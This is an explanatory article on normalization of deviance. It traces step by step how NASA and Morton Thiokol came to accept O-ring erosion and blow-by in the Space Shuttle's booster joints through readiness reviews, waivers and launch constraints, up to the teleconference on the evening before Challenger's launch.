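# Normalization of deviance: how reviewed anomalies become accepted, from the Space Shuttle to AI-made plans

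## What does normalization of deviance mean, and how did the Shuttle's reviews work?

Normalization of deviance is the gradual process by which an organisation comes to accept departures from what it expected of a design or plan. Engineers notice and report something the design did not allow for. Reviewers judge the risk tolerable, the operation goes ahead and nothing terrible happens, so the next, slightly larger departure seems ordinary by comparison. Diane Vaughan, an American sociologist, coined the term in her research on the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger and popularised it in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

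Two accidents define the concept. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986 because the seals in a joint of its right solid rocket booster failed and let hot gas escape. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003 because a piece of insulating foam had come off the External Tank during launch and damaged the heat protection on its left wing. NASA had seen both burned seals and shed foam for years on earlier flights and had kept flying. In *System Effects*, a later comparison of the two accidents, Vaughan wrote that technical experts "defined risk away" by treating one anomaly after another as normal.

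In Vaughan's account, "deviance" refers first to hardware that departs from expected performance, though many readers take it to mean misconduct. A rubber seal deviates if it burns when its designers expected no hot gas to reach it. The engineer who reports the burn, calculates how much rubber is left and defends the figure before a review board has broken no rule. Vaughan argues that following procedure strengthened the belief that it was safe to fly, because people who had followed all the rules thought they had done everything possible. Only outsiders, looking back after the accident, saw the result as deviant. In Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she attributes the Challenger launch to an "institutionalised process of normalising signals of danger".

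Safety training often uses the term more loosely. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind normalisation of deviance* (2017) gives the example of a driver who reads phone messages at the wheel, comes to no harm and makes a habit of it. The U.S. Army's *When Cutting Corners Becomes the Norm* applies the term to people who tolerate substandard practice and pass it off as efficiency. Both credit Vaughan, and the looser use has some basis, since the definition that Flight Safety Australia attributes to her includes the phrase "deviant behaviour". However, the two uses describe problems that need different remedies. A supervisor can deal with a skipped checklist by insisting on the checklist, but that does little good where staff already complete every form and record on those forms that they accepted the damage.

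From here on, the term has the narrower meaning of something that departs from the design's expectations but that an official review judges acceptable. NASA's case does not fit even this meaning perfectly, because managers also failed to report some information that the rules required them to report. Distinguishing the two kinds of failure requires knowing how the booster joint worked and what the review rules required.

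### The booster joint

Two solid rocket boosters, fixed to the sides of the External Tank, helped lift each Shuttle off the pad. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built their motors, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, Alabama, managed the work. Thiokol loaded the fuel into steel segments and sent them by rail to Kennedy Space Center in Florida, where crews stacked four of them to make one motor. Engineers called the connections made at the launch site "field joints." A nozzle joint connected the motor case to the exhaust nozzle at the bottom.

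NASA recovered the spent boosters from the sea so that Thiokol could use the cases again. Recovering them also let engineers take the joints apart after a flight and measure any damage to the seals.

In a field joint, the bottom rim of the upper segment, called the tang, slides into a U-shaped channel, called the clevis, on the top rim of the segment below. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, run around the booster and close the narrow gap between the tang and the inner leg of the clevis. The primary ring is nearer to the burning fuel, and the secondary ring is its backup. Heat-resistant putty lines the joint on the fuel side to keep combustion gas away from the rubber. Technicians could test the seals after assembly by forcing air through a small port between the rings, although the air sometimes blew holes in the putty.

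The rings rely on gas pressure to seal. The 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident describes the intended sequence. At ignition, the gas pressure displaces the putty, which acts like a piston and compresses the air in front of the primary ring. The compressed air then pushes the ring into the gap. This has to happen very early in ignition, because the gas pressure also widens the gap.

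Thiokol's designers had calculated that pressure would squeeze the joint tighter. In a 1977 test, engineers used water to pressurize the steel cases to about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor and found that the tang and the inner leg of the clevis bent away from each other, a movement called joint rotation. Analysis after the accident estimated that the gap at the primary ring of the lowest field joint widened by roughly 0.029 inches. The gap at rest on Challenger's failed joint had averaged about 0.004 inches. The primary ring therefore has to expand to stay in contact with the metal as the joint rotates, and cold rubber expands slowly. Joint rotation can also lift the metal clear of the secondary ring, which leaves the joint without a backup.

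Hot gas can damage an O-ring in two ways, and the difference matters for judging how much damage is tolerable. In the milder case, called impingement erosion, the ring has already sealed, and a jet of gas shoots through a hole in the putty and eats away rubber at one spot. The jet is brief because the gas has only a small closed space to fill. In the worse case, called blow-by, the ring has not yet sealed, and gas streams past it into the space behind, leaving soot or blackened grease. The passing gas also erodes the ring, faster and for longer than the jet does. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, told the Presidential Commission that the ring is then in "a race" to seal before it has lost too much material to seal at all.

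The nozzle joint also had two O-rings and suffered the same kinds of damage. In August 1985, engineers told NASA headquarters that erosion was more severe in the nozzle joint, but that the secondary ring would hold there and might not in a field joint. Erosion of the same depth was therefore a more serious warning in a field joint, where Challenger's fatal leak later occurred.

Originally, no damage was acceptable in either joint. The Presidential Commission found that neither Thiokol nor NASA had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings, much less burn them. That expectation is the reference standard in the O-ring case, the limit that applied before anyone had seen an anomaly.

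### From contractor to headquarters

NASA certified every Shuttle flight through the Flight Readiness Review, a series of reviews that went from the contractors up to headquarters. The highest level was Level I.

| Level | Who reviewed | What they had before them | What they certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| IV | Contractors, including Thiokol for the booster motors | Their own manufacturing, test and inspection records | In writing, that their hardware was ready to fly |
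| III | Project managers at Marshall and Johnson Space Center; Kennedy for launch support | The contractors' certifications and detailed technical assessments | That their part of the Shuttle or its launch support was ready |
| II | The Shuttle program manager at Johnson, in Houston | Endorsements from all the projects | That manufacture, assembly, test and checkout were complete and up to standard |
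| I | The Associate Administrator for Space Flight, with NASA's chief engineer, centre directors, project managers and senior contractor staff | A consolidated review of the whole mission, about two weeks before launch | That the mission could proceed once staff had closed the remaining open work |

At Marshall, the booster project also presented its case to the centre's director. After the Level I review, a Mission Management Team took over and was on call from 48 hours before launch until the crew had left the orbiter after landing. It met one day before launch to close remaining actions, discuss new or continuing anomalies and hear the weather forecast. Senior officials encouraged staff to report any new concern up to the launch.

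On paper this is a demanding process, and Vaughan describes it as adversarial and open to all. Engineers at Thiokol and Marshall had examined the rings and run the tests. The weakness was that managers in Houston and Washington depended on what those engineers and their project managers chose to present, and each review started from the conclusions of the one below. Senior officials could hardly question a problem that nobody had put on a chart.

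Thiokol signed its certification for Challenger's last flight, mission 51-L, on 9 January 1986, and the Level I review took place on 15 January. The Presidential Commission searched all the readiness documents, a stack several inches thick, and found no mention of the problem with the O-rings, the part that failed. NASA's own pre-launch investigation team concluded that staff had followed established procedure in the 51-L reviews but had not addressed critical safety issues with the boosters.

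### Criticality, waivers and launch constraints

NASA ranked parts by the worst consequence of their failure. Criticality 1 meant that the failure of a single part could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew. Criticality 2 meant loss of the mission, and Criticality 3 covered everything else. Criticality 1R meant that the part had a backup, and both would have to fail to cause a disaster. Analysts had to assume the worst conditions when assigning a rating. By the end of 1982, the field joint was rated Criticality 1, while the nozzle joint was still rated 1R.

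The rating mattered because Shuttle systems had to be fail-safe, meaning that they could suffer one failure and still end the mission safely. The rule exempted the primary structure, the thermal protection and the pressure vessels. Any other part without an adequate backup went on the Critical Items List, with a written rationale for keeping it. It also needed a waiver, which was formal permission to fly without meeting the requirement. Waivers were ordinary because the Shuttle could not have a backup for everything, but they turned a failure to meet the rule into a signed, approved document. Levels II and I approved a waiver for the field joint in March 1983.

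Ratings and waivers dealt with the design, while Marshall's Problem Assessment System dealt with faults that turned up later. It recorded each problem with its criticality and tracked it until someone closed it. Until March 1983, projects had to report all problems and trends on flight-critical hardware to Level II management in Houston. A revision that month, intended to streamline the paperwork, limited this requirement to hardware that projects shared and to the physical connections between their parts. The Presidential Commission found that none of Marshall's monthly problem lists for 1984 and 1985 went to Level II management.

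Each project was supposed to log in-flight anomalies and submit them through Level II for formal closure, so the definition of an anomaly determined which problems were logged. The Presidential Commission defined anomalies as "unexpected events or unexplained departures from past experience". By that definition, a burned ring hardly counts as an anomaly once it has happened many times, because it is now part of past experience. A definition based on the design avoids this problem by counting any behaviour that the design did not predict or allow, however often it has occurred. Arnold Aldrich, the program manager at Level II, reviewed the closure records after the accident. He testified to the Commission that the booster project had not considered O-ring erosion an anomaly and so had not logged it, which left no trail of reports from one flight to the next.

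The launch constraint was the strongest restriction short of grounding the Shuttle. Under a 1980 Marshall letter, an open problem on hardware rated 1, 1R, 2 or 2R constrained the launch until engineers had resolved it or had "sufficient rationale", such as a different configuration, "to conclude that this problem will not occur" on the vehicle about to fly. Project offices also had to inform Level II of every constraint. Marshall placed one on the boosters in July 1985 and did not tell Level II, one of the plain breaches of procedure in the O-ring case.

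Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster project manager, had the authority to waive that constraint and did so for each later flight. He told the Presidential Commission that, as he understood it, a constraint required the project to present data at the Flight Readiness Review on whether the latest damage was "within our experience base" (NASA's phrase for conditions already flown or tested) and whether the earlier analysis still held. This was a weaker test than the one in the 1980 letter, which required grounds to believe that the problem would not happen on the next flight. Mulloy's reading allowed engineers to launch even if they expected the problem to happen again, provided that it stayed within what they had already seen and could still explain.

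## How did NASA come to accept O-ring damage, review by review?

In 1977 NASA and Thiokol expected no damage to the O-rings, and by the end of 1985 they treated burned rings as routine. Each time the hardware behaved worse than expected, engineers found a reason why the next flight would still be safe, then used that reason as the limit for judging later damage. The table lists the main steps. NASA numbered the first nine shuttle missions STS-1 to STS-9 and then switched to codes such as 41-B, which did not always follow launch order. Depths are in inches, and the rings were 0.280 inches thick.

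| What engineers saw | Limit then in force | Argument for flying | New limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure tests, 1977–78: the joint opens and leaks | The joint closes under pressure | The tests were harsher than flight, and motors fired on the ground did not leak | An opening joint, with shims and larger rings to compensate |
| STS-2, November 1981: 0.053 of erosion in a field joint | No hot gas on the rings | A void in the putty let the gas in, and better handling would prevent voids | None set; the next flight's reviews did not discuss the damage |
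| Tests, 1982: the secondary ring may not seal | Two working seals | The primary ring is enough, and the secondary usually works | One dependable seal, under a waiver |
| 41-B, February 1984: erosion of 0.040 in a field joint and 0.039 in a nozzle joint | No agreed depth of erosion | Erosion can reach 0.090 at most, and a ring still seals with 0.095 missing | Erosion of up to 0.090 |
| 51-C, January 1985: gas passes the primary ring in four joints and heats a secondary ring | Erosion of a primary ring that has sealed | Freak cold, brief exposure and a second ring behind the first | Blow-by as an "acceptable risk" |
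| 51-B, April 1985: erosion of 0.171 in a nozzle joint's primary ring and 0.032 in its secondary | A predicted maximum of 0.070, and no erosion of a secondary ring | The leak check missed a faulty ring, and a higher test pressure will catch the next one | Some erosion of a secondary ring |
| 51-I to 61-C, August 1985 to January 1986: nozzle erosion of up to 0.075, and gas past the primary ring in two field joints | The worst damage already accepted | "Within experience base" | Damage of this kind no longer counts as an anomaly |

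### The joint that opened, 1977 to 1980

In a water-pressure test in September 1977, the joint that Thiokol had designed to close under pressure opened instead. Arnold Thompson, who supervised structural work at Thiokol, told the Presidential Commission he recalled the joint opening by up to 0.052 inches at the primary ring. Both rings leaked, and engineers who took the joint apart found pinches and cuts in the rubber.

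Thiokol nevertheless reported the test as a complete success. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of the Marshall center that is sympathetic to its engineers, explains the company's reasoning. The test crew had pressurised and released the same case and rings 20 times, and leaks appeared only in the last cycles. Thiokol's engineers concluded that each cycle had pushed the rubber a little further into the gap until it tore, and that the many cycles without a leak proved the joint was sound. They expected to prevent leaks in flight by assembling the joint carefully and inserting shims. These are thin metal clips that fit between the tang and the outer leg of the clevis and keep the rings squeezed.

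Some engineers at Marshall drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. In October 1977, Leon Ray wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable" and recommended a new tang. He then drafted two memos that his superior, John Q. Miller, signed and sent to his own superiors in January 1978 and January 1979. In the first, they warned of "hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure." In the second, they called Thiokol's view of the design "completely unacceptable." They objected that the joint relied on gas pressure to force the O-ring into a widening gap, whereas industry and government practice was to let the metal on either side squeeze the ring. They added that the secondary ring could lose contact with the metal. In February 1979, Ray took the data to two O-ring manufacturers and came back with further doubts about whether this type of seal suited the job.

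The Commission found no reply to Miller and no sign that Thiokol had received copies of the memos. Marshall's managers kept the existing joint mainly because full-size motors kept firing on the ground without leaking, seven of them by February 1980. They also trusted Thiokol's knowledge of solid rockets over that of their own staff, who knew liquid-fuelled rockets better. Both reasons were sensible, but the firings were an easier test than a launch. The motors lay on their sides, and after assembly, engineers crawled through them to pack putty into any voids. On later flights, hot gas reached the O-rings through voids like these.

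In 1980 a NASA committee checking whether the Shuttle was fit to fly asked for tougher tests, including motor firings at temperatures from 40 to 90°F and a burst test with one ring removed. NASA replied that the tests already done or scheduled were sufficient, given thicker shims and larger rings, and the committee accepted this. Three of the seven ground motors had fired with joints at 40 to 49°F and shown no damage, though the extra putty limits what those results prove.

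That November, NASA rated the joint Criticality 1R, on the grounds that it had a backup. The accompanying text on the Critical Items List contradicted the rating: once the motor reached about 40 percent of its maximum expected pressure, nobody could verify the secondary ring or know whether it would seal if the primary failed. When the Commission's staff asked Aldrich, the Level II program manager, about this wording, he said he would call it Criticality 1.

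### From two seals to one, 1981 to 1983

The Shuttle first flew in April 1981. On its second flight, in November, hot gas eroded a primary O-ring in a field joint to a depth of 0.053 inches, almost a fifth of the ring's thickness. NASA recovered no field joint with deeper erosion before the Challenger accident. Engineers traced the damage to a hole in the putty about as wide as a pencil. They blamed the hole on warm, humid air, which had made the putty tacky during assembly, and expected refrigerating the putty to solve the problem.

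Marshall told headquarters about the damage soon after the flight but did not log it in its problem-tracking system. In Appendix H of its report, the Presidential Commission traced what was said about the rings at each later Flight Readiness Review, and found that nobody discussed the 0.053 inches of erosion at any of the reviews for STS-3. The original standard, that no hot gas should touch the rings, therefore lapsed without any board deciding to drop it or considering whether that much erosion was tolerable.

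The next change went through formal channels. In 1982, Marshall's management concluded from high-pressure tests of the rings and tests of a lighter steel case that Ray had been right about the secondary ring. On 17 December, Marshall changed the field joint's rating from 1R to 1. Howard McIntosh, a Thiokol engineer, wrote the justification for flying with a single dependable seal. He cited leak tests, pressure tests, the ground firings and the record of the Titan III, a reliable Air Force rocket with one O-ring in each joint. The Titan was a weak precedent because its insulation fitted tightly across the joint, so the full force of the gas seldom reached the ring. The Shuttle's rings had only putty in front of them.

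On 17 March 1983, before anyone at Level I had signed the waiver, Mulloy told the Level I review that the matter was not an open item. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, approved the waiver on 28 March, a week before STS-6 flew. Two Level II officials said in interviews that NASA approved it so that STS-6 could fly. Weeks denied that this was the reason, and recalled that people in the program regarded the boosters as "one of the least worrisome things we had."

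After the rating changed, Mulloy, his predecessor George Hardy and the Shuttle program manager, Glynn Lunney, still believed that the joint had two working seals in nearly every case. They thought the backup seal would be lost only if the dimensions of the parts all fell at the unfavourable end of their permitted range. William Rogers, the Commission's chairman, told Lunney that this sounded "almost contradictory." The managers had a point about how often the backup would work, but NASA's rules required them to rate a part by its worst case. None of the official papers mentioned their private estimate. Years later, some documents at Marshall and Thiokol still listed the field joint as 1R, and presentations to review boards still cited the secondary ring as a reason for confidence.

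A way to stop the joint from opening already existed. In May 1982, NASA had chosen Hercules to develop a still lighter booster case made of wound graphite fibre. Its joints had a "capture feature," a steel lip on the tang that hooked over the inner leg of the clevis and held the two together. Marshall's engineers debated adding the lip to the steel boosters but decided to wait for test results on the new case, which was not fired at full scale until October 1984.

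### The margin argument, 1984

For two years after STS-2, engineers found no more O-ring erosion on any flight. They found heat marks on the nozzle O-rings after STS-6, but no one mentioned them in the next flight's reviews. Then 41-B, launched on 3 February 1984, came back with eroded primary O-rings in a field joint and a nozzle joint. Thiokol filed a problem report and, at a Marshall board on 2 March, told a Flight Readiness Review about the damage on STS-2 and STS-6 for the first time. Six days later, the charts for the next board described some erosion as "acceptable."

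Thiokol's engineers calculated that a jet of gas coming through the putty could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber before it stopped. In their laboratory tests, a ring with 0.095 inches missing still held a pressure of 3,000 pounds per square inch (psi), about three times that of the motor. They reasoned that even the worst possible jet would therefore leave enough rubber to seal the joint.

The gap between those numbers is 0.005 inches, a margin of about 5.5 percent. When the Commission asked Mulloy to quantify the "wide margin" he had spoken of, he gave a factor of two and a half. He was comparing the 0.125 inches that a ring could lose and still seal, as Thiokol had later shown, with the deepest erosion seen in a field joint, 0.053 inches. Alton Keel, the Commission's executive director, pointed out that the 1984 reviews had compared 0.095 inches with a predicted worst case of 0.090,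 and Mulloy agreed. Mulloy's factor was therefore based on the worst field-joint erosion seen so far, while Keel's percentage was based on the worst that Thiokol thought possible.

A ring that had sealed was safer than the 5.5 percent suggests, because the test pressure was much higher than the motor's. The calculation's more serious limitation was that it assumed the primary ring had already sealed when the jet struck, so it could not predict what would happen to a ring that sealed late or never.

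Several engineers objected before the next launch. Keith Coates of Marshall complained that Thiokol had not shown how well an eroded ring would seal, and he called its plans to resolve the problem "very weak." Miller warned that missing putty could cause both rings to burn. George Morefield, chief engineer at the contractor United Space Boosters, wrote to Mulloy that if a jet burned through the primary ring, it would then strike the secondary ring in the same way. He suggested a panel to consider whether the joint needed putty at all. None of the three asked NASA to stop flying. Mulloy later said that nobody had ever recommended halting flights until engineers could eliminate the erosion, though he conceded that the joint "wasn't performing to the standards that we set for ourselves."

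At the end of March, the Level I review approved 41-C while "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion." Hans Mark, NASA's deputy administrator, asked for a formal review of the joints, but NASA recorded his request as "Outside the Flight Readiness Review," so Marshall did not have to answer it before the launch on 6 April. After the approval, Lawrence Wear, who managed the motor under Mulloy, asked Thiokol to find out whether the erosion was acceptable and, if so, why. Thiokol sent a plan of work in May 1984 but did not deliver its full answer until August 1985.

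After that the reviews grew shorter. 41-C itself had nozzle erosion, and Thiokol prepared charts on it for the Marshall director's board, but nobody presented them, and the erosion wasn't mentioned at the next Level I review. The next flight, 41-D, had erosion in two joints and a little soot behind one primary ring, from the first blow-by in a field or nozzle joint in flight. In September, the term "allowable" erosion appeared in Mulloy's charts for the first time. Engineers normally use that word for a limit that a designer sets in advance, but the design had never allowed for this damage.

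### A test that damaged what it tested

Meanwhile, NASA was making the holes in the putty more common by raising the pressure of its leak check. Technicians did the check by forcing gas between the two rings, at first at 50 psi. In 1983, NASA had to change its putty because the manufacturer stopped making the old kind, and the new putty could hold back 50 psi by itself. A joint with a faulty primary ring might therefore pass the check. Engineers raised the pressure to 100 psi and then to 200, high enough to blow through the putty and test the ring itself. The higher pressure also reduced the number of failed checks, each of which required crews to take the whole booster apart and stack it again.

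In the nozzle joint, the Commission found O-ring anomalies on 12 percent of flights when the leak-check pressure was 50 psi, 56 percent at 100 psi and 88 percent at 200 psi. Each rate is based on only about eight flights, and the Commission's own flight-by-flight list gives 62 percent (five of eight) at 100 psi, but the increase is steep with either figure. The evidence for the field joint is less consistent. The Commission wrote that only one of the first nine flights had a field-joint anomaly and that over half did after the pressure was raised to 200 psi, but its list shows erosion, blow-by or heat marks in field joints on six of the 15 later flights before the Challenger accident.

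The new putty came into use at almost the same time as the higher pressures, so the flight record alone is not enough to separate their effects. But engineers had other reasons to suspect the leak check. In April 1984, Brian Russell of Thiokol reviewed the erosion history and the test data and concluded that the higher pressure might increase the chance of erosion. Mulloy later agreed with the Commission that blow holes were the main cause of erosion and that the leak check had created some of them.

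Thiokol and Marshall kept the higher pressure knowingly. A faulty ring that passed the check might not seal at all, while a hole in the putty would at worst make a good ring lose some rubber. This choice was sensible as long as the margin argument was right and the erosion was harmless, but it meant that the argument for accepting damage now supported a procedure that caused more of it. Marshall had asked Thiokol in December 1983 for data on how the check affected the putty, and in March 1985 Marshall staff were still complaining that Thiokol had done nothing.

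### Cold rubber, January to June 1985

On 24 January 1985, NASA launched 51-C with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest so far. Gas got past the primary ring in both nozzle joints and two field joints. In one field joint, it blackened the grease along 110 degrees of the booster's circumference and left heat marks on the secondary ring, which had never happened before. Boisjoly inspected the joint and described the grease as "jet black," and a chemical analysis found traces of putty and O-ring material in it.

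A week after the launch, Mulloy sent Wear an urgent message ordering that the next readiness review go through every case of erosion and blow-by. On 8 February, Thiokol gave Marshall its most detailed analysis yet and named temperature as a factor for the first time. Its engineers concluded that low temperature had "enhanced probability of blow-by" and that the next flight could behave the same way. They also concluded that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable."

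Thiokol gave three arguments for accepting the damage. First, the cold was unlikely to return, because it had come with what the company called the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Second, the erosion was still within the range seen on earlier flights. Third, the secondary ring had been exposed to the heat and had held, so the damage showed that the backup worked. The first argument was a weather forecast and gave no reason to think that the joint could tolerate cold. If cold made blow-by more likely, the natural response was to set a minimum launch temperature, but Thiokol did not ask for one. The third argument treated an event that nobody had expected as proof of safety, and it relied on a backup that NASA had officially stopped counting on two years earlier.

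The briefings became less detailed as they moved up through NASA's levels of review. Mulloy's 12 February briefing to Marshall's Shuttle projects board ran to 18 pages and included the remark about temperature. Nine days later, he told the Level I review that the risk was acceptable because of "limited exposure and redundancy," and the charts did not mention temperature. Boisjoly later said that Mulloy had objected to Thiokol's statements about cold from the start. Mulloy said that he could see no correlation, since damage had occurred on warm flights as well as cold ones. Neither Marshall nor Thiokol did a statistical analysis, which might have settled the question.

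Thiokol's engineers tested the rubber by squeezing a length of O-ring between two metal plates by the normal amount, then moving the plates apart about as fast and as far as the booster case expands at ignition. At 100°F, the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F, it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F, it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

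This was slow by Thiokol's own timetable for the joint. In a letter to Marshall on 9 August 1985, Russell wrote that the secondary ring would seal during the first 0.17 seconds after ignition, that it was less likely to seal after that, and that its chances were slight between 0.33 and 0.6 seconds. At 75°F, a mild Florida day, the ring in the test stayed out of contact for four times as long as that whole period. Thiokol had designed the test to study the secondary ring, so it drew a narrow conclusion. Russell told Marshall that the company had no reason to suspect that the primary ring would fail after the motor's first moments. But if the primary ring failed to seal at the start, the joint would depend on a secondary ring that might respond too slowly to help.

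### The ring that never sealed

Such a failure had already occurred in a nozzle joint on 51-B, which flew at the end of April 1985. When Thiokol's engineers opened the joint on 25 June, after another Shuttle had flown, they found that the primary ring had lost 0.171 inches, about 60 percent of its thickness, and the secondary had lost 0.032 inches. According to Boisjoly's own account in the Online Ethics Center's *Early Evidence of a Temperature Effect*, the engineers thought the primary ring might never have sealed during the two minutes the booster burned. He feared that the same thing would happen in a field joint during a cold launch.

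This damage should have ended the margin argument. Thiokol had by then lowered its predicted maximum erosion from 0.090 to 0.070 inches, and the damage was almost two and a half times the lower figure. Mulloy explained to the Commission that the prediction covered only rings that sealed, since blow-by removes more rubber. He was right about the physics, but his answer meant that the rule used to clear flights since March 1984 did not cover the most dangerous case.

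Within a week, the engineers had an explanation that let them keep the rule. Technicians had checked this joint at 100 psi, and tests showed that putty could hold that pressure and hide a ring that was not sealing. The engineers concluded that the ring had been faulty since assembly and that a check at 200 psi would catch any others. They therefore blamed the procedure and left the design unchanged. On 2 July, Mulloy presented the problem to the Level I review as "closed" and offered, for the first time, a rationale for accepting erosion of a secondary ring. The damage far exceeded the predicted maximum, but this was not pointed out in the charts.

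The explanation was plausible, but the ring's failure to seal did not prove that it had been incapable of sealing. A sound ring might also have failed because it responded too slowly. Thiokol's bench test had just shown a ring losing contact at 75°F, the joint temperature on 51-B. But the test imitated the movement of the booster case rather than the nozzle, so it does not show which explanation is correct. Nobody at the reviews seems to have raised the possibility of a slow response.

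Thiokol had also built ORING, a computer model of erosion. Its results suggested that gas was unlikely to burn through a sealed primary ring, or through a secondary ring after passing the primary. The model reassured both NASA and Thiokol, although it was based on flights and tests that had not ended in disaster.

Mulloy did treat 51-B as serious. In July he placed the launch constraint on the nozzle joint, but he then waived it for six flights in a row. Sally Ride, an astronaut who served on the Commission, asked him why he had not put a constraint on the field joint as well. She argued that the predictions for both joints rested on the same kind of analysis, so its failure in the nozzle joint should have made the field-joint figures "at least … suspect." Mulloy said he had not really thought about the question before. He said crews already checked the field joints at 200 psi, and this guaranteed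 a primary ring capable of sealing. The check addressed rings damaged or badly fitted during assembly, but not Ride's point that the predictions had lost their credibility. The secondary ring was also less likely to save the vehicle in the field joint.

In an interview two years after the accident, Mulloy judged the decision more harshly. He said that if there had been a "fatal error" of engineering judgment, it was concluding after 51-B that it was acceptable to fly with such damage.

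### Warnings and a plan, July to October 1985

Boisjoly wanted faster action, and on 31 July he wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering. In *SRM O-Ring Erosion/Potential Failure Criticality*, Boisjoly (1985) told Lund that the company had "mistakenly accepted" a policy of flying without fear of failure while it studied the problem. If what had happened to the nozzle joint happened to a field joint, he wrote, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, because the secondary ring could not keep up as the joint opened. The result would be "a catastrophe of the highest order." He asked for a dedicated team to work first on the field joint, and Lund announced a task force on 20 August.

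The day before that announcement, Thiokol and Marshall had briefed NASA headquarters in response to Mark's request of April 1984. The presenters described every known case of erosion and called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint "most critical." They reported that five of 111 primary rings had eroded in field joints and 12 of 47 in nozzle joints. Because each flight carried several rings, damage looked rarer when counted per ring than per flight. Yet the failure of one ring could be enough to lose the shuttle. The presenters concluded that it was safe to continue flying as long as crews checked every joint at 200 psi, kept the seals clean and squeezed the rings properly. A permanent fix would take 27 months. Marshall had already ordered 72 steel segments with the capture feature in July.

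Headquarters did not hear about the resiliency tests. According to *The Challenger Accident*, Marshall apparently told Thiokol to drop from the conclusions a sentence saying that lower temperatures made the sealing problem worse.

The investigations disagreed about how much senior officials knew. The Commission criticised Marshall for keeping the launch constraint and the concern about cold from Levels I and II, though it also found that the August briefing was detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) put less weight on communication. It concluded that all levels of management had heard about the flaws in the joint, and that the fundamental problem was years of poor technical decisions. The record supports the committee on the erosion itself, because Level I had explicitly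 accepted it in March 1984 and saw its full history in August 1985. But the Commission's criticism holds for the launch constraint and the concern about cold, because senior officials had not been told about them.

The task force made slow progress. On 1 October, Robert Ebeling, who managed the motor's ignition system at Thiokol, opened a report to his superior with the word "HELP!" He wrote that the team was "constantly being delayed by every possible means" and was producing more paperwork than engineering data. Three days later, Boisjoly complained that even NASA could see that others at Thiokol were blocking the team. Money was part of the reason. Thiokol could earn up to 14 percent of its contract's value for saving costs and delivering on time, but at most 1 percent for its safety record. It was also paying for the redesign work itself, and to get extra funds it would have had to submit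 a change request admitting a fault in its design.

Marshall's managers said afterwards that they had never seen these memos and that nobody at Thiokol had told them the joint was unsafe. In September, though, James Kingsbury, Marshall's head of science and engineering, had complained to Mulloy that work on the seals did not seem to have the priority he attached to it. Ebeling told other members of the task force that he thought Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the seals. He later told the Commission that he had voiced this concern, but "not to the right people."

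### How the problem left the books

By the autumn of 1985, O-ring damage took up a line or less in the readiness reviews. In September, Level I reviewers heard that nozzle erosion on 51-I was "within experience base." In October, 61-A had the deepest nozzle erosion since 51-B. It also had blow-by in two field joints, the first field-joint anomaly since the cold launch in January, though the rings there were undamaged. At the next Level I review, Mulloy described the nozzle erosion as "within previously accepted experience," and the Commission found no mention of the blow-by. After 61-B, which had erosion in both nozzle joints and blow-by in one, he reported no flight anomalies.

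Mulloy later explained that because NASA had accepted the risk of erosion and expected it to occur, it was "no longer considered an anomaly" that had to be resolved before the next flight. He agreed when Robert Hotz, another member of the Commission, said that the designers had expected no erosion, that managers had then set a limit based on measured erosion, and that they had raised the limit as their experience of damage grew.

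In December, Marshall asked Thiokol to help clear items that had been open in Marshall's tracking system for six months or more, including the O-ring problems. Russell drafted a request to close them, giving 17 reasons, including the work that the task force still had to do. Engineers normally closed a problem only after fixing it and verifying the fix. When Rogers asked why he had proposed closing a problem he was still trying to fix, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it."

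The staff who ran the system recorded Thiokol's request to close the problem on 18 December 1985 and marked it "considered closed" on 23 January 1986. Mulloy and Wear testified that they had rejected the request and that the closure was an error. Mulloy said the launch constraint was missing from the reviews for Challenger's last flight because of this error, since the quality staff who normally reminded reviewers of open problems had seen nothing open. But the Level I review took place on 15 January, eight days before the problem was marked closed, so his explanation fits the dates only if the December entry was enough to stop the reminder.

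At that review, Mulloy reported "No 61-C Flight Anomalies" and "No Major Problems or Issues." 61-C had launched only three days earlier, and its boosters had not been available for inspection when Marshall held its own last board on 13 January. The boosters turned out to have erosion in one field joint and one nozzle joint, and blow-by in the other nozzle joint. The Commission found a waiver of the launch constraint for each of the six flights before Challenger's last, but no record of a waiver or of the constraint for Challenger's last flight.

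## Why did the engineers' warning on the eve of the launch fail?

Challenger's readiness reviews ended without discussing the O-rings, so Thiokol's engineers had less than a day to raise the subject once they learned how cold the launch would be. On 27 January 1986, NASA postponed the launch until 9:38 the next morning because of crosswinds. Early that afternoon, Wear asked a Thiokol manager whether the company was concerned about the forecast, given what it had said about cold after 51-C a year earlier. The manager phoned Utah, and Ebeling called the engineers together. He recalled that they were "very adamant," because the temperature would be far below anything they had flown or qualified the motor for.

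### The evening of 27 January

Ebeling told Allan McDonald, who directed the booster motor project for Thiokol and was at Kennedy for the launch, that the temperature might fall to 18°F. Kennedy's forecast was a low of 22°F and about 26°F at launch. McDonald asked his colleagues in Utah for charts and a recommended launch temperature, and said the recommendation should be an engineering decision.

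Participants in a first call, at 5:45 p.m. Florida time, understood Thiokol's position differently. Judson Lovingood, deputy manager of Marshall's Shuttle projects office, thought the company was recommending a delay and advised his superior, Stanley Reinartz, to alert Aldrich at Level II. Reinartz thought Thiokol had only raised questions that needed looking into. He told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that it was his decision not to take the matter to Level II.

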